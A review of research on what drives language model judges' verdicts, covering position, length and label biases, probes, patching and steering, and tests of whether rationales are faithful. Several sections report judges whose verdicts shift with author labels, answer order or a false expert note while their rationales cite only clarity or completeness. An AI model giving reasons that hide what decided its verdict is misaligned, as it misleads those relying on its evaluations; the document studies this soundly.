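# What Drives a Language Model Judge's Verdict: Evidence from Probes, Attribution and Interventions

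## How judges reach verdicts and how their internals are studied

A language model judge is a language model that compares or scores answers from other models or from people. It receives a prompt with a question, one or more answers and instructions. It replies with a verdict, which is either a preferred answer or a score, and often with a rationale, in which it gives reasons for the verdict. Researchers have begun to study judges' internals by reading the numbers a model computes while it processes text (its activations), tracing the verdict back to parts of the network, and editing activations to see whether the verdict changes.

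Language model judges spread because the alternatives were poor. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes expert assessment as thorough but costly, hard to scale and prone to inconsistency. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count word overlaps with a reference text, cost almost nothing but do badly on open-ended writing such as stories. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

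Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, and any bias in the judge then shifts the ranking. They also use judges to produce training data, an application that *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls "learning from AI feedback". A judge picks the better of two answers, and a training method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) makes another model more likely to write answers like the chosen one. If the judge chose an answer because it was longer, that model learns to write longer answers.

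### Formats, verdicts and rationales

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and assigns a score, such as 1 to 10. Either format can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of models compared, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Gu and colleagues describe pairwise prompts with no tie option, with one tie option, and with separate options for "both good" and "both bad". The format also limits which biases can arise, since a judge that sees only one answer can't favor whichever answer comes first.

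*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the judge gives its verdict in a few tokens, either a score or a choice of "A" or "B". This is convenient for internal research because a long evaluation is reduced to a handful of numbers at one place in the text.

Prompts differ in whether and when they require the judge to explain its verdict. Gu and colleagues reproduce a prompt for comparing two news summaries that tells the judge it need not explain its choice. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, requires detailed feedback before the score or choice, on the grounds that reasoning first makes scoring less arbitrary and easier to interpret. *Judging the Judges* (2026) required five models to return a structured verdict of A, B or tie together with their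 reasoning.

The order of the rationale and the verdict matters because a language model writes from left to right, and each new token depends only on the text before it. A rationale can therefore influence the verdict only if it comes first. Even then it may not, because the model's activations may already have favored one answer before the first word of the rationale. In that case, the rationale may only justify a choice that some other factor had determined.

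Zheng and colleagues print an example in which GPT-4 compares two answers about the Federal Reserve buying bonds. In its rationale, GPT-4 criticizes Assistant A's answer as repetitive and praises Assistant B's for three clear examples. Zheng and colleagues count such explanations among the advantages of LLM judges because they make the output "interpretable". That advantage depends on the rationale being faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the verdict. Everything GPT-4 wrote about the two answers may be true, but the rationale would still be unfaithful if GPT-4 reached its verdict because B's answer was much longer. Testing whether a rationale is faithful therefore requires evidence about what produced the verdict, which comparing the rationale with the answers cannot provide.

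### The documented biases

A cue is a feature that should not affect a quality judgment, such as the order of the answers or the name attached to one. Studies repeatedly report four biases, and Zheng and colleagues found early signs of each.

- Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it stands in the prompt; when the judges compared two similar answers from the same model and then saw them in the opposite order, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%.
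- Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favor longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing; padding a list with a rephrased copy of itself fooled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%.
- Author-label bias is a shift in the verdict that comes from the name attached to an answer; Claude-v1 favored "Assistant A" as a name, apart from its preference for the first place.
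- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers beyond what their quality warrants; GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave themselves higher win rates than humans did, though Zheng and colleagues thought their data too thin to establish the effect.

The models in those tests are long out of date, but the problems remain. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists position, verbosity and self-preference among the known biases of judges, and recommends judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

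That recommendation relies on the swap test, in which a researcher has the judge evaluate the same pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time. A position flip occurs when the preferred answer changes. An order-averaged verdict is the mean of the judge's preferences over both orders. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a win only when an answer won in both orders and everything else as a tie. The swap test requires no access to the model's internals. It can show that order mattered for a given pair, but not how the judge reached either verdict.

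### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. The few facts about transformers needed to follow the experiments come from *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for locating and changing mechanisms inside language models.

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Mistral-Small-24B, an open model used as a judge in *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers.

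Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head working at one token assigns weights to the earlier tokens, collects information from them according to those weights, and brings it to the current token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) then transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. Leaving out some normalization steps, the update at layer l is

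x(l+1) = x(l) + attention output + MLP output

so the vector at the end is the starting vector plus everything that every head and MLP has added along the way.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a pairwise judge the quantity of interest is the difference

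m = logit(A) − logit(B)

at the decision position, the last token before the verdict. If m is positive, the judge leans toward A. Most of the methods below ask what is present in the residual stream when the model computes m, or what makes m move.

Because each token can attend only to earlier text, the judge processes the first answer without access to the second, but can draw on the first when processing the second. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias might come from this left-to-right design or from the training data, but left the question for later work.

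All of this requires access to the model's weights. A commercial judge behind an interface normally returns only text, so outside researchers do this work on models with public weights.

### Tools for reading and editing activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. The researcher runs the judge over many pairs, stores the vector h at a chosen layer and token, and labels each pair with the property y, such as "answer A is longer" or "human raters preferred A". The probe then learns a weight vector w and a constant b in the logistic formula

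P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

while the judge stays unchanged. A common score for probes is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. A high score on new data shows that h contains information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show that the model does anything with that information, a limit that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) states outright. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recall that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 built up a rich catalogue of what activations contain, and they urge care about what one may conclude from such presence.

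The logit lens applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model had stopped there, so it needs no training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that intermediate states can be decoded in the output vocabulary because the model refines its prediction step by step. If the logit for "A" already exceeds the logit for "B" at layer 25 of 40 and stays ahead, the verdict could be decoded by that layer. A negative result is weaker evidence, because intermediate layers may hold information in a different arrangement from the one the unembedding decodes, as Zhang and colleagues warn. A variant called the tuned lens fits a small correction for each layer to address this.

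Direct logit attribution uses the fact that the final vector is a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formula. If f is the output of one head or MLP at the decision position, and u(A) and u(B) are the unembedding vectors of the two verdict tokens, the component's direct contribution to m is

f·u(A) − f·u(B)

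A large positive value shows that the component directly pushes the output toward A. The method misses any effect the component has through later components, and Mukherjee and Sitaram found that direct attribution in judges often ranks components differently from experiments that switch them off.

Gradient-based attribution estimates how much m would change if an input word or an internal component changed slightly. Edge attribution patching scores the connections between components by multiplying the change in a sender's output between two runs by the sensitivity of m to the receiver's input. Scoring every connection takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Zhang and colleagues treat such scores as hypotheses that interventions should confirm. Raw attention weights are even weaker evidence, and Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally regard them as unfaithful explanations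 of what a model does.

In patching, also called activation patching, the researcher intervenes by copying an activation from the model's run on one input into the same place in its run on another, then measures the change in m or in the verdict. If the verdict changes, that location carried enough of the difference between the two inputs to decide the outcome. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for these experiments, also covers path patching, which edits only the information that one chosen component passes to another.

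The interpretation of a patching result depends on the two inputs. Mukherjee and Sitaram patch between the two orders of the same pair. A judge with no position bias should answer "A" in one order and "B" in the other, so a patch that flips the letter locates the decision but is not evidence of position bias. A study of length bias needs two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in length.

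Ablation removes something from the computation. The researcher can set a head's output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or project a single direction out of the residual stream. For a direction ŵ of length one, the last option is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

If m changes, the rest of the model was sensitive to what the researcher removed. Ferrando and colleagues warn, however, that setting an activation to zero can put the model in a state it never reaches on real text, and that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which hides its role.

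Steering adds something instead:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets how far activations are moved along it. A common choice of v is the mean activation over examples with a property minus the mean over examples without it. If the verdict changes, this shows that moving activations along v can change the output. Steering can fail even where a probe succeeds. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports near-perfect internal representations in a hazard-recognition task, but neither steering nor the other mechanistic methods in the study could correct the model's errors.

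Some studies apply these tools to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognizable concept.

### Decodable, causally influential, causally used

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is causally influential if editing the activations changes the verdict. It is causally used if the judge relied on it in reaching its own verdict. They present evidence for decodability and causal influence in their judges, but do not settle whether the information is causally used.

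A probe can detect a feature in a judge's internals even if that feature doesn't affect the verdict. Suppose a judge's residual stream at the decision position holds two numbers: q, an estimate of how much better A is than B, and d, a record of how much longer A is than B. On ordinary pairs, d lies between −2 and 2. A probe for "A is longer" will score almost perfectly, whether or not the later layers use d.

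If the later layers ignore length, then m = q, and editing d does not change the verdict even though length is decodable.

Now suppose that d has no effect on m while it stays between −3 and 3, and that the later layers add the excess to m once d goes above 3. For a pair with q = −2 and d = 1, the judge computes m = −2 and picks B. A researcher who steers with α = 5 raises d to 6, which adds 3 to m and flips the verdict to A. Length causally influences the verdict under steering, and a paper could correctly report the flip. But length never affects the verdict on an ordinary pair, because d stays between −3 and 3 without steering.

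Finally, let m = q + 0.8d. On a pair with q = −1 and d = 2, the judge computes m = 0.6 and picks A. If d were zero, it would compute m = −1 and pick B. The judge causally uses length, and length decided this verdict, so a rationale that praised A's clarity but omitted its length would be unfaithful. On another pair, with q = 3 and d = 2, the judge picks A with or without the length term. Length contributed to the margin but didn't decide the verdict, and it is less clear how much a rationale should mention it.

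Ablation can also lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that length does not matter. If the residual stream holds two copies of d, and the probe finds one while the verdict depends on the other, ablating the probe's direction leaves m unchanged. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied small sequence models on tasks such as counting open brackets, removed the direction a probe had found, and trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. Because the information was still present, neither a large drop in task performance nor a drop near zero could show whether the model needed it. Jiang's remedy is to remove probe directions one at a time until no linear probe beats chance, and only then measure the drop in task performance.

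A convincing case for causal use would thus need edits that stay within the range of ordinary activations, reach every readable copy of the information, and change verdicts on ordinary pairs in the expected direction. Many purposes do not require meeting this demanding standard. Mukherjee and Sitaram point out that a decodable signal can improve evaluation whether or not the judge relied on it. Establishing faithfulness does require it, because a faithful rationale by definition names what the judge used. Faithfulness also concerns a single verdict, and an average effect over hundreds of pairs does not show what the judge used in any one of them.

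### Controls

A probe trained on vectors of several thousand numbers can easily fit noise. The basic safeguard is to train the same probe again on shuffled labels. This second probe should do no better than chance on new data, and if it does, something is wrong with the setup. Hewitt and Liang developed the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word type a fixed random label, so a probe could score well only by memorizing the labels. They called the gap between a probe's score on the real task and its score on this control task selectivity. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

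Simply shuffling labels does not reveal whether a probe relies on a shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could score well by detecting how far into a reasoning text a state came from and predicting the usual success rate at that point. The study therefore also shuffled labels only among states from the same point, so the control probe could still use this shortcut. The real probes still did better in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 0.26 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

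A probe trained on a judge to predict "humans preferred A" may have learned only which answer is longer. Shuffling labels among pairs with a similar length difference would test for this. Mukherjee and Sitaram instead use regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before fitting the probe. This does not control for features they didn't measure.

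A judge dataset often contains the same pair of answers in both orders, or the same question with several answers. If versions of a question appear in both the training and test data, a probe can do well by recognizing the question. To prevent this leakage, all versions of a question should stay on the same side of the split. A harder test holds out a whole benchmark or a whole judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram try both, and they compute uncertainty over model families because judges from the same developer are not independent evidence.

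Interventions need their own control because a large enough edit will disturb any model. The standard control is a random edit of equal size: a random vector of the same length for steering, a random subspace with the same number of dimensions for ablation, or the same number of randomly chosen heads. When Jiang deleted every direction from which a probe could read the target, two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 0.03 when random subspaces of the same dimension were deleted. Matching the dimension is not always enough, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. In one of Jiang's models, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the tiny effect of removing it did not show whether the model needed the information.

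## What written rationales leave out: the behavioral evidence

A researcher can test a rationale without access to the judge's weights by changing something the judge should ignore, keeping the answers the same, and comparing the verdicts and rationales. If the verdict changes and neither rationale mentions the altered detail, at least one of them is unfaithful. These tests need a few extra queries per pair of answers and work on commercial judges, so methods that read activations are worth using only if they find something these tests miss.

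### The swap test applied to rationales

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan twice, once in each order. One answer came from GPT-3.5 and the other from Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, and each gave seven tips. They instructed GPT-4 not to let the order influence its decision. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it as "more detailed and organized" and cited its advice on dress code and language. When the order was reversed, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer as more detailed and cited its advice on titles and eye contact.

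Each rationale is plausible by itself. Vicuna's answer does omit dress code, and GPT-3.5's does omit titles. But the two texts had not changed, so their content alone cannot explain two opposite verdicts. Let q be GPT-4's margin for GPT-3.5's answer on content alone, and let p be a bonus for whichever answer comes first. The margin for GPT-3.5's answer is then

q + p when it comes first, and q − p when it comes second

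and the winner changes only if p is larger than the size of q. Suppose q = 0.3 and p = 0.8. The margins are 1.1 and −0.5. Without the bonus, GPT-3.5's answer would have won in both orders, so order decided only the second verdict. If q = −0.3, the margins are 0.5 and −1.1, and order decided only the first. The swap test gives the same result in both cases. It shows that at least one rationale left out a factor that decided the verdict, but not which one.

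The reasons in the rationale may still have played a part. GPT-4 may have given more weight to dress code when that tip came early in the prompt. The rationale would then include a real influence but omit the order, even though a different order would have changed the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) raises a similar difficulty outside judging. It gave models pairs of yes/no questions that reversed the two items compared, so that giving the same answer to both was contradictory. Models often did so anyway, and switched arguments to justify it. Recalling different facts each time could produce the same pattern, although the paper gives several reasons to think the models were rationalizing.

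Reading a rationale more carefully is unlikely to reveal the problem. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of twelve judges in seven languages, had annotators guess each verdict from its rationale without seeing the question or the answers. When a judge had disagreed with human raters, the annotators recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of its rationales and the human verdict from only 2%. The rationales clearly supported the judges' verdicts even when people thought those verdicts were wrong, so a rationale that fits its verdict is not necessarily faithful.

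### How much a position flip proves

Judges sometimes change their verdicts when nothing in the prompt has changed. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, measured this directly. One judge, qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the images changed places and 10.5% when it received the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract the second kind of change from the first:

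excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition

By this measure, order changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for each of five language model judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The swap test therefore detects less bias in the newer judges, but emotional tone and invented citations affected them no less than the older ones.

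Order matters a good deal for older and smaller judges, which remain in use. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges kept an average of 64.8% of their verdicts when the two answers were swapped, ranging from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. They chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. In the other changed verdicts, the judge called a tie in one order but not the other.

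Even without a repeat baseline, a flip rate above 50% can rule out pure noise. If a judge picks one particular answer with probability r, independently each time and regardless of order, its verdict flips with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most 50%. If it ignores content and picks the first answer with probability f, its verdict flips with probability f² + (1 − f)², which is at least 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this reasoning to identify a Gemma judge that picked the first answer in about 88% of its choices. Llama and Qwen judges had flip rates below 50%, where the flip rate alone cannot distinguish noise from a milder position bias.

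Flips are also concentrated on pairs close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare school texts that teachers had already ranked by readability. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and on 96% of the most distant quarter. The formula above predicts this, because even a small p changes the winner when q is near zero. A high flip rate may therefore reflect a dataset full of near-ties, and it is weak evidence about what drives the judge on clearer pairs.

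A verdict that stays the same when the two answers swap positions is not evidence that the judge's rationale is faithful. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass this swap test on every pair, because changing the order doesn't change the length of either answer. Its rationales could praise clarity each time, and the test would not detect the mismatch. To test factors other than position, researchers have to vary them separately.

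### Labels that change verdicts but not the reasons

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested language model judges with false labels. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of Reddit questions with long explanatory answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Below each pair they added a sentence about each text, giving either a date (2025 or 1950) or a source (a human author, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source). GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash then judged every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time and the texts left in place.

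The study defines the verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, and the cue acknowledgment rate as the proportion of rationales that explicitly mention the label as a reason for the verdict. The published shift rates, however, are differences between two selection rates. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and the second 1950, and in 42% when the labels were swapped, so the reported shift is 30 points. In this figure, a flip toward the older label cancels one toward the newer, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts flipped.

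The acknowledgment rate was zero for both judges, both datasets and every label. The judges' rationales cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. The argument from the swap test also applies to the date labels on ELI5, where each of the 30 or more flipped pairs contains at least one verdict that the label decided. At least 30 of GPT-4o's 200 rationales therefore omitted a deciding factor, unless the flips came from random variation between runs, which the researchers tried to prevent by setting the temperature to zero.

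Other shifts were smaller. On ELI5, GPT-4o moved 18 points toward "expert" over "unknown", but only 7 toward "human" over "unknown" and 4 toward "human" over "language model". With 100 pairs, a 4-point shift is a net change of four verdicts, so chance could explain some of the differences behind the study's full ranking of expert, human, language model and unknown.

Some of these labels may be relevant, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date and an expert's answer may deserve more trust. Relying on the date or the expertise could then be justified, but the rationale should have mentioned it. A more important limitation is that the judge had to give its choice before its reason, so these results do not show what it would write if it had to reason before choosing.

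*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The format still put the verdict first. The LitBench results for the date and education labels follow, with shifts toward "2025" and "educated" in percentage points.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: rationales that mention it | Education: shift | Education: rationales that mention it |
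|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

GPT-4o's date figures are identical to those in the earlier study, so they add no independent support. The largest shifts are still hard to dismiss. Qwen3 changed at least 74 of 100 verdicts when the education label changed, but mentioned education in only about 26 of 200 rationales. Even if all 26 explained verdicts that the label decided, at least 48 other rationales for such verdicts would have omitted it.

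On ELI5, two judges often mentioned the labels in their rationales. Gemma-3 mentioned the date in 46% of them and education in 58%, and Qwen3 did so in 57% and 76%. The date still shifted their verdicts, by 37 points for Gemma-3 and 32 for Qwen3. On LitBench, the same judges almost never mentioned the date, but their verdicts shifted by about as much. Across all judges and labels, the average shift rose from 18 points on ELI5 to 23 on LitBench, while the average acknowledgment rate fell from 10% to 2%. How often a judge acknowledges a cue on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how often it will on another.

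Judges can also mention a label that has no visible effect on their verdicts. On ELI5, Gemma-3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its rationales and Qwen3 in 46%, yet their verdicts shifted by only 0 and −3 points. This gap may arise partly because the study counts any explicit reference to the label as a mention. Gender labels produced neither mentions nor a consistent shift. A rationale that omits a label is faithful if the label did not affect the verdict. The studies average the acknowledgment rate over all pairs, but it would be more informative if it covered only the pairs whose verdicts flipped.

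A judge that reasons and gathers evidence before its verdict may mention a cue openly. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code and query databases to check another model's work. They added a false note that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's. To reduce the effect of random variation, they compared the majority verdict from three runs with the note to the majority verdict from three runs without it for each item. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

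In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 database records had arrived correctly but still failed the work, naming the cue in its rationale: "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." In another, a judge confirmed that the model had moved all 21 files but failed the work, calling some of the placements "debatable". The quoted reasons do not mention the expert, although the judge had passed the same work without the note. Brown and colleagues do not report how often each kind of rationale occurred, so the examples show that open deference happens but not that it is typical.

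### Cue invariance and changes in the explanation alone

The label studies ask whether a rationale mentions a cue. A cue could also alter the reasons without changing the verdict, for example by making the judge describe an "expert" answer as authoritative when it would have preferred that answer anyway. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, cover both possibilities with a requirement that they call cue invariance. Let X be the texts, C the cues, r the verdict and e the explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if

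P(r | X, C) = P(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

where φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as its similarity to another text. The first equation requires the verdicts to stay the same on average when the cues change, and the second requires the same of the explanations. Tapwal and colleagues treat this as necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient, since a judge could ignore every label and still misreport how it weighed the texts.

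They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries, under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: one summary has the label "LLM" and the other "TradML", for a traditional program that extracts sentences from the document.
- Flip: the same labels, exchanged.
- Placebo: a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- Reveal-After: the judge gives a verdict under exchanged labels, then sees the correct ones and may revise it.

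In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so even the "true" labels did not mark a real difference. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges could also declare a tie, but with the ordinary prompt they always picked a winner and had to explain a difference that people could rarely see.

Labels had a large effect on which summary won, but a preference for one label over the other does not explain the effect. Without labels, Gemma-2-9B preferred summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 comparisons. With the true labels, which marked summary 1 as "LLM", it preferred summary 1 every time. When the labels were swapped, it still chose summary 1 in 800 comparisons, whereas a judge that simply favored the "LLM" label would have switched to summary 2. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose summary 1 in all 1,000 comparisons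 with both the true and the swapped labels.

To study the explanations separately, Tapwal and colleagues kept only the pairs with the same verdict under Blind and Flip. They converted the two explanations to vectors and measured the distance between them as (1 − cosine similarity)/2, which runs from 0 to 1. The average was between 0.75 and 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. This result needs checking, because a distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be strange for two short explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The study also doesn't report the distance between two blind explanations of the same pair under slightly different prompts, so it is unclear how much of the change the labels caused. Separating changes in explanations from changes in verdicts is useful, but these numbers are weak evidence that labels reshape explanations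 even when the verdict stays the same.

The proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge commit to its evidence before it states a preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, with supporting quotations. It can't edit the notes afterwards, and must use only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The totals determine the verdict. Under this procedure, Gemma-2-9B declared 937 ties without labels and 925 with the correct ones. Judges revised 5 to 22% of their verdicts after seeing the correct labels, compared with 76 to 85% under the ordinary prompt.

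A prompt that asked for reasoning about the same four criteria without locking the notes did not help in the same way. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 9 to 14% of verdicts moved toward it under this prompt, compared with 4 to 11% under the ordinary prompt and at most 2% under Proof-Before-Preference.

The remedy may work less well in other settings. A procedure that produces many ties will look stable on pairs that are truly tied, and the main tests provide little evidence about pairs that clearly differ in quality. The prompt for the notes also includes the labels, so a label could influence which evidence the judge writes down. Locking the notes would then preserve that influence in the verdict. The study reports no confidence intervals.

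### What changing the input cannot settle

With enough pairs and a repeat baseline, these tests can establish that a cue changed a judge's verdicts on average, but they are less informative about a particular verdict. If the cue is a label, a researcher can also run the pair without it, as Brown and colleagues did with the expert's note, and see which verdict the judge gives. Order has no neutral condition, because one answer must come first.

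Testing one cue at a time can also miss factors that decide a verdict together. Suppose a judge's margin for answer A is 3.5, the sum of −1 for content, +1.5 for an expert label and +3 for greater length. Moving the label to B turns +1.5 into −1.5 and leaves a margin of 0.5, so A still wins. Making the answers equally long removes the +3 and also leaves 0.5. Because A wins both times, each cue appears not to matter, but without both cues the margin would be −1 and B would win. A rationale that credited A's content would be wrong about why A won, though neither test would reveal the error.

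The effect of length is difficult to test because changing an answer's length requires rewriting it. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and humans did so in 60.2%, but the longer answers also differed in content. Lukassen and colleagues have the same problem with emotional tone, since a rewrite meant to change only the tone may also make an answer less clear.

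All of these tests also depend on someone choosing the cue. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automates part of that choice. Its system uses language models to propose factors that might influence decisions on a task, then flags any factor that has a statistically significant effect on the outcome but that the model under test does not cite as a justification. Across seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, the system found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that earlier work had not identified, as well as known effects of gender and race. The same approach might work for judges that compare answers, though the study did not test them. It would still miss any factor that the language models failed to propose.

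## Predicting a position flip from a single reading

A swap test requires a second judgment for every pair of answers. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested whether its result could be predicted from the first judgment alone. They trained a probe on the residual stream just before the judge gave its verdict in one order, to predict whether the opposite order would change the preferred answer. The probe did better than several signals that don't require reading the residual stream. It is less clear what the probe detects, because the judge had already written some reasoning when the residual stream was read, and position flips have more than one cause.

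### The label, the judges and the probe

Let v(a, b) be the place, first or second, of the answer that the judge picks when answer a comes first and answer b second. The label is then

flip(a, b) = 1 if v(a, b) = v(b, a), and 0 otherwise

The two answers swap positions between runs, so a judge that picks the same position both times has picked different answers. The probe uses only an activation from the first run, so it has to predict the verdict on the second prompt before the judge has processed it.

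The four judges were Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all small by current standards. They compared 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes each pair as one correct and one incorrect answer to a question on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. Flip rates ranged from 0.315 to 0.504, or about 168 to 269 pairs per judge.

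These rates depend heavily on the dataset. JudgeBench is hard for open models. The 50 judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested on it matched the correct label only 51.6% of the time, and 54.5% after averaging over both orders, so many of the flips may come from pairs that the judges could barely tell apart. On a different set of 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 44.4% of cases for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

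Each judge wrote brief reasoning before its verdict, and the researchers recorded the activation between the two. They then fitted a linear probe with regularization, which penalizes large weights. Regularization is necessary because the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token, far more than the number of pairs.

To score the probe fairly, Shaik and colleagues used nested grouped cross-validation. An outer loop sets aside part of the data for testing, and an inner loop splits the rest to choose settings such as the layer, so the test data have no influence on the choice. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, explains that probe scores vary a great deal across layers, so picking the best layer on the test data would inflate the result. Grouping keeps related examples on the same side of each split. Shaik and colleagues do not report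 which layers the inner loop chose, so their results provide little evidence about where in the network the information appears.

### How much the probe adds to simpler signals

The probes reached AUROCs of 0.621 to 0.850, depending on the judge. Shaik and colleagues compared them with a baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, the logits of the verdict labels, the answer lengths and the judge's initial choice. The probes beat this baseline by 0.062 to 0.113. These ranges imply that for the judge with the lowest probe score, the baseline scored between 0.508 and 0.559, close to guessing. For the judge with the highest probe score, it scored between 0.737 and 0.788, so the baseline achieved at least two thirds of the probe's improvement over guessing.

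With 534 pairs, an AUROC near 0.62 has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so the smallest margin is not large compared with sampling error. However, testing both predictors on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise than testing them on separate samples would. The advantage also appeared in all four judges.

Confidence is a weak predictor of position flips, however. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had judges compare search results for relevance in both orders. In about 75% of the pairs that ended in a tie, the judge contradicted itself while being more than 95% confident both times. The activations beat a baseline built partly on confidence, so they contain information beyond confidence, but a predictor based on other information might predict flips equally well.

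### Why the initial choice has to match

A probe could predict flips quite well by detecting nothing more than which answer the judge is about to pick. Suppose a judge leans toward the first place, so that all its flips come from picking the first answer twice, while its stable verdicts divide evenly between the two places. Every flipped pair then has an initial verdict of "first". Half of the stable pairs have an initial verdict of "second", and a predictor that knows only the initial verdict ranks them correctly. The other half are ties, which count as half correct. The AUROC is

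0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

which is higher than the lowest probe score in the study, even though this predictor knows nothing about the particular pair beyond the verdict itself.

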